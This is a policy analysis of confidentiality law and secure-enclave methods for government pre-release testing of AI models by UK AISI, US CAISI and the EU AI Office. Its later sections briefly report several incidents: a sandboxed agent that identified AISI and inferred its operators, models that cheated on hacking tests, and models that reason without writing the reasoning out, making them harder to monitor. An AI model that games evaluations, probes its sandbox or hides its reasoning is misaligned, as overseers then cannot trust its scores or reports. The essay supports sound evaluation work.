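Defenders of allied testing can add that an allied agency has other ways to learn the same things. The NSA can tell it, as with the cryptography findings. It can also buy the released product, wait for an open model to catch up, or steal the information. In 2014 *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers, and *Der Spiegel* wrote that the NSA had obtained the source code of some products. Other Snowden documents described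 how GCHQ had hacked Belgacom, the main telecoms company in Belgium, a NATO ally.

This is a good reply to the fear that testing will show GCHQ roughly what an American model can do, because GCHQ will probably learn that anyway. It is a weaker reply when the concern is details, because the US government chooses what to share and may send Britain only a warning about an attack rather than the working attack itself. Breaking into OpenAI to get those details would put GCHQ's relationship with the NSA at risk if the Americans found out. A test gives British officials lawful access without that risk, and they may see things that neither the NSA nor the developer planned to show them.

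The reply is also weaker for the EU, because most member states have no comparable intelligence relationship with Washington. A demand from the AI Office could give European officials information that their own agencies would find hard to get. However, there is no documented route for passing information from the AI Office to those agencies, while AISI names the national security community as a partner.

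For a developer deciding whether to let AISI test a model before release, giving it a version without safeguards deserves more concern than the test report. GCHQ can learn about the model's general abilities from the Americans or the published results, but it can't easily get early use of an unguarded model from either. If AISI can use the model only through accounts on the developer's servers, the developer can check its logs for activity that doesn't resemble testing, such as searches for flaws in a foreign government's systems. The developer wouldn't have those logs if AISI had the weights.

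## What confidentiality promises bind foreign governments to do

A developer can check its logs to see what AISI's testers did with a model, but it can't track what happens to a document once AISI has a copy. From then on, the developer relies on promises of confidentiality. The most important of these are in the terms on which AISI receives unreleased models, which neither AISI nor the companies have published. The laws that apply to those terms are public, and they limit what AISI can promise.

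### Four kinds of promise

Officials can owe a duty of confidentiality for several reasons, and only some of them give the developer any rights.

| Source of the duty | Who has to keep the secret | Who can enforce it | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the developer | The government body that signed | The developer, in court | Usually compensation |
| Non-binding memorandum between governments | Both governments, as a matter of good faith | Nobody in court | A complaint, or less cooperation in future |
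| Secrecy law | Officials, and sometimes contractors | Prosecutors or employers | Prosecution or dismissal |
| Security classification | Everyone cleared to see the document | The government that classified it | Loss of clearance, dismissal or prosecution |

English courts can also enforce a duty of confidence without a contract, if a company shared a secret in circumstances that made its confidentiality obvious. But a developer that sues the British government will have trouble getting an order to stop a disclosure before it happens, because the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 generally prevents courts from granting injunctions against the Crown in ordinary civil claims. A judge can instead declare that the disclosure would be unlawful, and ministers would normally respect the declaration.

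Compensation is a poor substitute because the developer would have to prove its loss. The developer might be able to do that if a rival copied its filter, but would struggle if a GCHQ officer read a description of the filter and told nobody outside the agency.

Classification protects the government's interests, which may differ from the company's. If CAISI classifies its findings about a model, the public can't read them, and neither can the developer's engineers unless they have clearances.

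### Britain

AISI's public statements describe its policy and make no commitments to any company. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, planned to publish only selected results and to restrict proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. But AISI's parent department, DSIT, told companies in the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), that AISI would share test outcomes with policymakers, regulators and other countries where the models would be deployed, though only when this was safe, secure and appropriate. Developers therefore had fair warning that AISI might share results abroad.

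Anyone can ask AISI for documents under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and its parent department has to answer. Five exemptions are most likely to protect a developer.

| Section | What it covers | Can the public interest override it? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from or about the intelligence agencies, including GCHQ | No |
| 24 | Information that the government must withhold to safeguard national security | Yes |
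| 27 | Confidential information from another state, or information that would harm foreign relations | Yes |
| 41 | Information that somebody gave the department in confidence | Not directly, but it can defeat the claim of confidence |
| 43 | Trade secrets, or information that would harm commercial interests | Yes |

Section 41, which seems the natural fit for a developer, covers only information that the department obtained from somebody else, and only if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that somebody could take to court. It would cover a developer's account of its filters but mostly not AISI's own report on how its staff got past them, although a competitor or a criminal might find that report more useful. The department would have to protect the report under section 43 or section 24 and weigh the public interest in releasing it.

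According to *Section 41*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees the Act, marking information "confidential" is not enough to protect it from disclosure. The department must show that it received the information in confidence and that it would have no public-interest defence for disclosing it. A developer that had hidden a serious danger from its customers might therefore lose this protection.

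The department has defended its refusals fairly well. In December 2025 the ICO let it withhold records of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment, partly on commercial grounds. A month earlier, the ICO had rejected a complaint about national-security redactions in a report connected with the 2024 general election. But the department had at first withheld that whole report and released the redacted version only during the ICO's investigation, so a persistent requester can sometimes get part of a document that was initially withheld in full.

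The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some leaks a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. It applies to AISI's staff, who are civil servants, and to government contractors. But it protects particular kinds of government information, such as defence and intelligence, and has no category for company secrets. An AISI researcher who gave a start-up details of a developer's training method would probably not break the Act, though AISI could dismiss them and the developer could sue.

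Some test results would be covered anyway. The Act prohibits disclosures that are likely to result in a crime, which could well include disclosing a working jailbreak for a model that is good at hacking. It also protects confidential information from another state if disclosing it would be damaging, and its confidentiality may be enough to show damage. Criminal law can therefore give the description of a filter more protection if AISI gets it from CAISI than from the company that built the filter.

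The developer can't start a prosecution. In England, the attorney general has to consent to most cases under the Act, and the director of public prosecutions has to consent to those about information useful for committing crimes. *The Official Secrets Acts and Official Secrecy*, a House of Commons Library briefing, put the number of prosecutions at fewer than one a year. The Act probably deters leaks mainly because officials who leaked would lose their careers.

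None of this stops AISI from passing a developer's report to GCHQ. The Freedom of Information Act covers release to the public, and the Official Secrets Act allows civil servants to disclose information as part of their official duties. A contract would not prevent the sharing either, because section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone give information to an intelligence agency for any of the agency's functions. Under that section, doing so does not breach a duty of confidence or any other restriction on disclosure, "however imposed".

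On that wording, AISI could give GCHQ the report even if its contract with the developer forbade it, and the developer would probably have no claim. A court might read the section more narrowly, but a developer's lawyers shouldn't count on that. The section permits such transfers but doesn't require them, so AISI can still refuse. A promise from AISI not to pass on the report is useful as a statement of policy, and breaking it would damage AISI's relations with developers, but it gives them little legal protection.

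The British government's standard terms for buying services also let a department share a supplier's confidential information with other central government bodies, and with Parliament on request. AISI isn't buying anything when it tests a model, so a developer can ask for stricter terms, but officials may well start from the standard ones.

### The United States

CAISI's original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were memoranda of understanding, and Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding. CAISI has not published the renegotiated versions. These evidently allow a developer's information to go beyond CAISI, since NIST describes them as supporting information-sharing and staff from other agencies can join the tests.

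CAISI also uses a stronger type of agreement, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced one with a non-profit that makes software for secure computation. Federal law forbids an agency to disclose a partner's trade secrets learned under a CRADA. The agency can also withhold the results of the joint research for up to five years if they would have counted as trade secrets had the partner supplied them. This avoids the gap in Britain's section 41, because CAISI could protect its own findings about a developer's safeguards as well as the documents it received.

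American law protects trade secrets reasonably well even without a CRADA. The Freedom of Information Act exempts from disclosure trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone else. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer should get that assurance in writing, even in a memorandum that isn't otherwise binding.

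Developers also get better notice of public requests for their information than they do in Britain. Under a 1987 executive order, an agency that may have to release a company's confidential information must normally tell the company first and let it object. If the agency still decides to release the information, the company can sue to stop it.

The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Violators can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their jobs. Unlike the Official Secrets Act, it is aimed at the kind of information developers worry about. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that companies can't sue under it directly, and it doesn't apply to foreign officials.

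A developer might get compensation by another route. In 1984 the Supreme Court considered pesticide data that the chemical company Monsanto had given the government. It held that disclosing the data could amount to taking Monsanto's property, for which the government would have to pay, but only if the law had explicitly guaranteed confidentiality when the company submitted it. A vague reference to "appropriate handling" in an agreement with CAISI would probably not be explicit enough.

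People outside the government find it hard to get even its rules for reviewing models. In August 2026 the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release. The group's *Complaint* (2026) noted that a White House official had acknowledged that the framework was unclassified. Three weeks after the request, none of the agencies had produced any records, according to the group's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), and the group sued.

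The Intercept (2026) had more success with another lawsuit, obtaining more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though many of the pages were heavily redacted. A determined journalist may therefore eventually read parts of a developer's agreement with a government, but is less likely to get the technical details.

Some American protections are temporary. A 2015 law shields companies that share information about cyber threats with the government and limits public disclosure of what they share. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Protect Democracy reported that, as of September 2026, the law was due to expire at the end of that month unless Congress extended it. Developers relying on this law should check that it is in force on the day they send information.

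### The European Union

Article 78 of the AI Act is the clearest secrecy rule of the three systems, because its drafters wrote it for AI companies' information. It requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must secure it properly, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Article 78 does not cover disclosures that EU trade-secrets law allows, including some by whistleblowers and the press.

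The EU's founding treaties separately oblige its officials to keep companies' business information secret, even after they leave their jobs. The Commission can discipline staff who break this duty, and a company can claim damages from the EU in its courts. An individual has won such a claim. In the 1970s Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Roche, secretly gave the Commission evidence of the company's anticompetitive practices. The Commission later handed over documents that helped Roche identify him, and Swiss police arrested him. In 1985, more than ten years after his arrest, the European Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half of his losses.

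Article 78's secrecy duty does not affect the authorities' rights to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders, or anyone's obligation to provide information under a member state's criminal law. A national authority that receives information in confidence from another must consult that authority before disclosing the information, but the originating authority can't veto the disclosure. By contrast, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, requires the originating authority's prior agreement, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

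The Commission and the member states can also share confidential information with regulators in another country if the exchange is necessary and they have an arrangement with that country that guarantees adequate confidentiality. It is doubtful whether this allows the AI Office to send a developer's documents to AISI, which has always said that it isn't a regulator, or to CAISI, which isn't one either. The Commission could argue for a broader reading, but a developer could reasonably object.

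Journalists can ask the Commission for documents under a 2001 regulation. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. But the company can't just assert that everything is secret. In 2020 the Court of Justice upheld decisions by the European Medicines Agency to release study reports that two drug companies had wanted to keep confidential, because the companies had not explained specifically enough how the release would harm them.

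### Whether the developer has to be told

These laws mostly protect companies' information from publication. They do much less to control who reads a document inside the government, and the developer often has no right to find out who has read it.

| Who wants the information | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police or an intelligence agency | No duty to tell | No general duty | No duty in Article 78 |
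| A legislature | No duty to tell | No general duty | No duty in Article 78 |
| A journalist | Official guidance encourages it | Usually, if the agency may release the information | Yes, unless the answer is already clear |

An agency's confidentiality promise may not keep a developer's information from legislators. US agencies can't use the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions to withhold information from Congress. If a congressional committee demanded a developer's safeguard report from CAISI, CAISI could ask the committee to keep it confidential but couldn't guarantee that it would. In Britain, a parliamentary committee can ask ministers for papers, although ministers usually decide what to provide. A politician who read a developer's secret aloud in either legislature would be immune from a lawsuit over the speech.

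Even when the law provides for it, notice helps a developer much less after its information has been shared than before. A developer that learns of a journalist's request can explain why publication would be dangerous, and officials may listen. If it learned of a transfer to GCHQ only afterwards, it could complain but couldn't undo the disclosure. Governments are least likely to give advance notice when national security is involved.

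### A safeguard report crosses three borders

Suppose a US developer sends AISI a report on an unreleased model's safeguards. The report describes how the filters work and identifies two weaknesses the company hasn't fixed. Under the contract, AISI may use the report only for testing and may not share it outside the institute without the developer's consent, unless the law requires it.

The developer is well protected at this point. It has a contract and is owed a common-law duty of confidence, and section 41 protects the report from public requests. If an AISI employee leaked the two weaknesses, prosecutors could argue that the leak was likely to result in crime. However, AISI could already lawfully give the report to GCHQ without telling the developer.

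AISI then discusses the report with CAISI, because both are testing the model. The contract requires the developer's consent for this, and the agreement between the two governments can't replace that consent. The US Department of Commerce did not mention companies' confidential material when it announced the agreement. If AISI did not ask the developer first, it has breached the contract, but the developer may never find out, particularly if the two teams only talk.

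The Trade Secrets Act binds any CAISI staff who receive the report, since it covers what they learn in the course of their work, but Britain's contract with the developer does not bind them. The American exemption for commercial information would probably still apply, because courts have treated foreign government bodies as "persons" who can supply such information.

The developer's right to notice is less likely to carry over when AISI passes a report to CAISI. The 1987 order requires American agencies to notify whoever submitted the information, which in this case is AISI. If somebody later requested the report from CAISI, CAISI could satisfy the order by notifying only AISI. A developer that had sent the report directly to CAISI would be entitled to notice, so it may be safer to give the report to both institutes than to let one pass it to the other.

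Anything CAISI tells AISI in return counts as confidential information from another state. Section 27 and the Official Secrets Act give it stronger protection in Britain, but the British government will consult the US government, not the company, about releasing it. If the developer wanted the information released, for example to publish CAISI's praise for its filters, it could not make that decision itself.

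Some weeks later the model goes on sale in Europe, and the EU AI Office asks AISI for the report. The AI Act gives the office no power over the British government, so AISI can refuse, and its contract requires it to refuse unless the developer agrees. If AISI sends the report anyway, Article 78 requires the AI Office to protect it. But the rule about consulting the authority that supplied the information applies only to authorities within the EU system, so the AI Office could warn member states about the two weaknesses without consulting AISI or the developer.

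The AI Office could instead demand the report from the developer, which would risk a fine if it refused. The developer is still better off this way, because it knows about the request, can mark the trade secrets, and can argue that the office doesn't strictly need the passage on unfixed weaknesses. If the office sends its request to AISI, AISI should forward it to the developer.

Finally, a journalist who has heard about the report requests it from all three governments. In London, the department would probably refuse under sections 41 and 43, and it may not even have to confirm that it has the report. It would rely on section 27 to withhold notes of the conversation with CAISI, and on section 23 to withhold any NCSC comments on the report. CAISI would rely on the exemption for commercial information. The Commission would have to consult the developer unless it was already clear whether it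 should release the report.

The developer needs all three to refuse to release the filter description. If the Commission released it, the British and American governments would have little reason to keep withholding the same text. It also becomes much harder to show that publication would do harm once the company has fixed the weaknesses and replaced the filters.

### How medicines regulators came to share trade secrets

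Medicines regulators have faced a similar problem for longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterparts inspect drug factories, and each could save work by reading the other's reports, but the reports may describe how a company makes its products.

European regulators had sent the FDA complete reports since 2003, according to FDAnews' *FDA, EMA Agree to Expanded Sharing of Inspection Information* (2017), but the FDA wouldn't share trade secrets in return without the affected company's permission. The two sides made written confidentiality arrangements in 2005 and 2010, and in 2012 Congress allowed the FDA to share trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments. The FDA first had to certify that the foreign government had the legal authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect them. According to FDA Law Blog's *Another Brick in the Wall*, the FDA was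 presumably unwilling or unable to certify the Europeans until 2017.

That August, the FDA formally recognised that its EU counterparts could protect such information (European Medicines Agency, *Strengthening EU-US cooperation in medicine inspections*, 2017). This recognition came 14 years after the first complete European reports and five years after the change in American law. The FDA still needed a separate agreement with each EU country before it could send unredacted reports to that country's regulator, according to *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information* (Brennan, 2017).

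The European promise, which the FDA has published, contains several terms that an AI developer would like. The EMA and the Commission's health department may use trade secrets about factory inspections only for "civil, administrative regulatory purposes". They must normally tell the FDA promptly if a court or parliament tries to obtain its information. They may pass trade secrets to a national regulator only if that regulator has its own arrangement with the FDA, and they must tell the FDA when they do. In return, the FDA promised not to publish European information without its owner's written permission, unless the Europeans confirm that it is no longer confidential.

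However, both texts expressly state that neither promise creates legal rights or obligations. The notices go to the other regulator, not to the drug company. If the EMA broke its promise, the FDA could stop sending reports, but the company couldn't rely on the promise in court. The arrangement works because both regulators expect to need each other's reports for decades.

CAISI and AISI have a much shorter history, and CAISI has no publicly known equivalent of the 2012 law. If the FDA needed a specific power to send trade secrets abroad without a company's permission, CAISI probably needs a similar power or the developer's consent to send a developer's trade secrets to AISI, so a developer can reasonably insist on being asked first.

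The precedent is less reassuring about intelligence use. GCHQ has little interest in a secret method for coating tablets, so drug companies had less reason to fear that a regulator would pass it on. But the precedent does show that a government can accept a short, specific written limit on how it uses another country's trade secrets.

### What to ask for

A developer negotiating with AISI should ask for a binding contract under English law, with disputes heard in English courts. If it sued in California instead, it could spend years arguing about whether Britain was immune as a foreign state. The contract should cover AISI's own findings about the model and its safeguards as well as the documents the company supplies, since British freedom-of-information law treats the two differently.

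The most useful clause would commit AISI to using the model and the information only to assess risks, help fix them and warn people who need protection. That would rule out using a model without safeguards to look for ways into a foreign ministry's network. The clause would not fully bind GCHQ, because of the 2008 Act, but it would give AISI's staff a clear reason to refuse an improper request.

AISI should also name the bodies that may receive the developer's information and ask the developer before adding another. The developer could consent in advance to CAISI receiving it if CAISI agrees in writing to notify the developer directly of any request to release the material. A similar condition could apply to Canada.

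AISI will need an exception for emergencies. If a test reveals a flaw that attackers could use against hospitals that week, AISI shouldn't have to wait for the developer's lawyers to reply before it warns anyone. The contract could let AISI warn the NCSC immediately, limit the warning to what defenders need, and require AISI to tell the developer within a day. AISI might accept the same deadline for reporting a suspected leak.

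The developer can ask AISI to notify it of public requests and parliamentary inquiries, and to let it comment before AISI replies. AISI can agree to this, but it can't promise to refuse every request, because a contract doesn't override the Freedom of Information Act. It is also unlikely to promise notice of every transfer to an intelligence agency. As a compromise, AISI could confirm once a year whether it has shared the developer's information with anyone outside the agreed list, without naming the recipients, though the government might reject that too.

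The developer should also set a deadline, perhaps 90 days after launch, for AISI to delete or return the company's documents. AISI could keep its own findings to compare with later models. Accounts and passwords should expire before that deadline. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, there is no common framework for how developers grant or revoke evaluators' access, so developers and evaluators have to settle those terms in each contract.

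If AISI breaks the agreement, suspending its access will usually be a better remedy for the developer than suing, because AISI would lose much of its purpose if developers stopped cooperating. The contract should therefore let the developer suspend access after a serious breach without proving financial loss.

The AI Office is in a stronger position, because a developer that sells in Europe risks a fine if it stops cooperating. The developer can still ask the office to explain why each document is strictly necessary and to confirm its deletion, and Article 78 supports both requests. It can also ask the office to record which officials and outside experts have read each document. It could ask for notice before the office shares anything with a member state or another country, though the article does not require such notice.

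## How tests can be run so that less is disclosed

If a developer doesn't send a document to a foreign evaluator, it doesn't need the evaluator to promise to keep that document confidential. How much the evaluator learns depends largely on where the model runs, who reads the model's answers and what the testers can take away.

Evaluators also have information to protect. UK AISI wants to keep its questions from developers, partly because a model that has trained on a test will score too high on it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. Some questions also draw on classified knowledge. AISI sees the ability to use national security information as an advantage of state testers, but a precise question about making a nerve agent can reveal which step the government thinks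 would stop most terrorists.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, a Google DeepMind article, that usually either the evaluator takes the risk of handing over its questions or the developer takes the risk of handing over its weights.

### Servers, site visits and secure rooms

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to keep the model on its own servers and give AISI's testers accounts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends controls that auditors in other industries already accept. Accounts would expire automatically, each tester could open only what the job requires, and the system would record who connected and what they did.

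The two sides are likely to disagree about that record. A full log would help the developer catch a tester who was copying the model or using it to look for flaws in a foreign ministry's network, but it would also contain every test question and might reveal a good deal about the testers. In April 2026 UK AISI described putting an open-source AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A developer with complete transcripts of a similar test could read such details.

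One compromise is to log the time, the account and the amount of text, but not the text itself. This would reveal large-scale copying but not a single request for help breaking into a ministry. The two sides could also encrypt the full log so that opening it requires a key from each, and open it only if they suspect misuse. AISI would still have to trust the developer not to keep another copy, since the developer's servers must process the questions in readable form.

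AISI's staff can study the model's internal workings at the developer's offices without the weights leaving the building. The developer can screen visitors, escort them, keep sensitive documents in a reading room and bar outside devices from its wireless network. AISI might not have to fly everyone in from London, since it announced a San Francisco office in 2024. But the developer can record any questions the testers type into its computers. Export law also still applies, because the deemed-export rule covers foreign visitors.

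A government that wants to use classified questions will prefer a secure room that it runs itself, with isolated computers and a few staff with security clearances. This protects the questions well, but if the computers have no outside connection, the developer has to bring the weights into the room and rely on the government not to keep a copy. A room at an American laboratory would keep the weights in the United States, but AISI might then have to show its questions to the Americans. Clearances can also take months, so both sides would need to choose their staff long before a test that may last four days.

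| Arrangement | What the developer still exposes | What the tester still exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | The model's answers | The questions, unless the developer keeps no record of them |
| Developer's offices | The answers, and whatever staff show the visitors | The questions, if they run on company computers |
| Secure room run by the tester | The weights | Whatever cleared company engineers see |
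| Secure enclave | Whatever results both sides agree to release | Whatever results both sides agree to release |

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a computation while hiding its contents from the machine's operator. The developer can load its model into the enclave and the government can load its test questions, and neither has to show the other what it loaded. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in detail.

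Before either side sends anything, both check the machine through a process called attestation. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a report on the software it has loaded. For each layer of that software, the report contains a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. Both sides compare these hashes with the ones they expect. This is only useful if they know what the software does, so ideally anyone can read the source code, rebuild it and get the same hash.

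If the hashes match, the developer encrypts its weights, the government encrypts its questions, and both send the encrypted files to the enclave. Only the software they have just checked can decrypt these files. The chip encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key, so anyone who opened the machine and copied the memory would get only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

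The programs are harder to deal with than the data. The developer has to supply code that runs the model, and the government may supply code that marks the answers. A program could be written to hide the questions in an outgoing message, so each side reviews the other's code before approving it. If the code contains secrets, its owner can black out those parts, provided the enclave's software confirms that they use only functions from an agreed list, such as ones that can add numbers but can't send anything over a network.

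The test starts once both sides have approved it. The enclave sends the results to the agreed recipients and then shuts down. Either side can rent the machine, and the only special power the renter gets is to switch it off.

These measures protect the secrets from the machine's operator unless the operator colludes with the chip's manufacturer, somebody extracts the chip's secret numbers, or the software has a flaw. The manufacturer is a concern for a foreign government because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which make the chips in the trials that Trask and colleagues describe, are all American. AISI might well trust them with a private set of hacking challenges, but Britain is unlikely to trust them with its most closely guarded knowledge of nuclear weapons.

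### Three trials

AISI took part in the first trial, in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenMined, the non-profit whose PySyft software managed the approvals. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that anyone can download, and that AISI supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. The whole process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, but loading the material, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that. The testers could also see the model's architecture (the design of its network), which Anthropic would presumably want to hide for a Claude model.

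This showed that two organisations could agree on a test and run it in an enclave. But the model and the questions were both public, so neither organisation had to trust the enclave with a real secret.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a group at the University of Cambridge, goes further in one respect, by connecting the test to the product that customers later use. In the proposed design, the enclave releases a single overall score and publishes a signed record of which model received it. A second enclave can then prove to customers that it is running the same model. This would help with a problem AISI often has, that a developer may launch a different version from the one it sent for testing.

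The Cambridge group built a prototype with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests. The prototype produced only 1.84 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per second, against 202 for the same model on a graphics chip (GPU), because its enclave ran on ordinary processors instead of the GPUs that normally run AI models. At that speed, a hacking attempt that needed a million tokens would take more than six days instead of about 80 minutes.

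The paper puts the cost of using the enclave at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this appears to be the figure for an ordinary processor with no enclave. By the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. Compressing the model also seems to have hurt its performance. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version.

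Enclaves on GPUs avoid most of this penalty. The 2024 trial used one, and Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA figure of less than 5% extra computing. They used another in 2026 for the first trial with real secrets on both sides, which tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, asked the model questions from a test called AILuminate that had never been given to any model, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers.

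A foreign government body has now tested a private American model this way, which is progress. But the protection had gaps, and most of them favoured Google. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and the engineers considered it too much work to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not check all of it. Outsiders also could not rebuild Google's enclave software and get an identical copy, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

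An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the company that operates the machine. In this trial, Google both operated the machine and developed the model, and it supplied part of the attestation, the proof that the machine was safe. That is probably acceptable for questions about hate speech, and Google had little reason to cheat in a public demonstration. A government with classified questions should insist on a cloud run by another company and an independent check of the attestation.

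The trial also used a small model on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of those GPUs just to hold its weights, and the largest models are bigger than that. The GPUs would have to exchange data constantly, and the timing of their messages could reveal something about the model's design. *Frontier AI Auditing* warned in January 2026 that such techniques needed to become significantly more efficient before they would suit frontier models. The Gemini trial that year didn't settle whether they are now efficient enough.

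CAISI may help close this gap. Its agreement with OpenMined is meant to produce evaluations that protect both the developer's secrets and the data owner's, and NIST intends to use what it learns in voluntary standards. If CAISI and AISI adopted the same standard, a developer could approve the software once and use it with both agencies.

### What testers lose

Every restriction on access makes some tests worse. The table, based mainly on Charnock and colleagues, shows the least access usually needed to answer each question.

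| What the government wants to know | Least access that usually suffices |
|---|---|
| Does the released product refuse dangerous requests? | Ordinary queries |
| Could the model help an attacker who got past the safeguards? | Queries to a version without safeguards |
| Did the model cheat or hold back? | Full answers and visible reasoning, sometimes internal access |
| What could an attacker train the model to do? | Fine-tuning |
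| Does the model have abilities that no prompt has brought out? | Fine-tuning or internal access |

Ordinary queries are good at showing that a model can do something dangerous, because one success is enough. They are much worse at showing that it can't, because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, and a weak result may mean only that they chose poor ones. Charnock and colleagues report that attacks on a model's internal workings have uncovered dangerous abilities that querying missed.

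Scores can also overstate a model's ability. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A tester who received only the final score could mistake cheating for skill, so AISI reads the transcripts. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes the reasoning in transcripts a less reliable guide. This strengthens the case for access to models' internals, which developers are least willing to give.

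Charnock and colleagues suggest basing testers' access largely on how much the model has changed. Queries might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability would justify letting testers fine-tune the model and see some of its internals. They would reserve full internal access for the biggest changes, or for tests that will decide whether the company launches the model. By that standard, Mythos Preview would probably have justified more access than almost any other model, though it is also the kind of model whose secrets a developer most wants to protect.

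An enclave could ease this conflict. AISI could write a program that examined the model's internal activity inside the enclave and released only a score, so the testers would never see the activity itself. None of the three trials tested this approach. The developer would also have to limit the program's output. For example, testers who can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out its size and parts of its design.

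Enclaves suit a fixed set of questions better than exploratory work. AISI's testers often read a failed attempt, rewrite the prompt and try again, and under the procedure used in 2024 each new program would need approval. If each approval took about 27 minutes, as it did then, approving ten changes would take about four and a half hours. The two sides could approve a flexible program once, but a program that lets testers ask anything gives the developer less assurance about what information they will take out.

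Testers already have little time with a new model. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most external evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the two sides need a week to review code and check hardware, they should do it before the model is ready, perhaps by rehearsing with an older one.

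Hacking tests are particularly hard to run in an enclave. A model may need tools and a simulated company network, all inside the enclave, for many hours. In the tests that went wrong in July 2026, UK AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet, because a human attacker would have it. An enclave that can't send messages out wouldn't allow that access, though it might also be safer. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run.

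### What these methods can't hide

Some results are sensitive however well the two sides protect the test. A spy can learn from a score that an unreleased model can break into a hospital's network. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that AISI published its warning about Mythos Preview's hacking ability within a week. The warning did little harm because Anthropic had already announced the model, but the same warning would have been valuable to an intelligence agency a month earlier. The cryptography findings of 2026 are a more extreme case because the result itself was dangerous to disclose.

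The tester also has to read what the model writes. In the Gemini trial, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers, while Google saw nothing. If AISI ran a hacking test this way, it would obtain any working attack code the model produced without the developer knowing. The developer could no longer check its logs for searches that looked like spying, or report a newly found flaw to the software's maker before GCHQ could use it.

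A two-way enclave protects the weights and the questions, but it also hides any misuse from the developer. For a developer worried mainly about intelligence use, it could therefore be worse than ordinary access through the developer's own servers with full logs. An enclave that releases only a score, as in the Cambridge design, would prevent such misuse, but then AISI couldn't check for cheating.

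As a compromise, the enclave could release the scores and a random sample of transcripts, which a few named people at AISI would read. It could also send any suspected flaw in real software to AISI and the developer at the same time. This would require a program that reliably recognised such flaws, and it might reveal something about AISI's questions. For the developer's findings, a yes-or-no statement is sometimes enough. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's, without handing over the results.

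Loading the weights into an enclave in London would probably still count as exporting them, so the developer should keep the enclave in the United States and let AISI send it encrypted questions. This arrangement still wouldn't satisfy a White House that objected to AISI getting any early results.

### Managed access at chemical plants

Chemical weapons inspectors have a similar problem. They need to know whether a plant is making banned weapons, but the plant's owner wants to protect its recipes, and a military site may have unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, handles this through managed access, a set of rules on what a site may hide and what it must do in return.

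The rules matter most in a challenge inspection, which one member country can demand at a site in another. According to the treaty text on the Federation of American Scientists website, the request must specify the site and the suspected violation. The inspected country can then remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It can also limit the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists, so that inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes.

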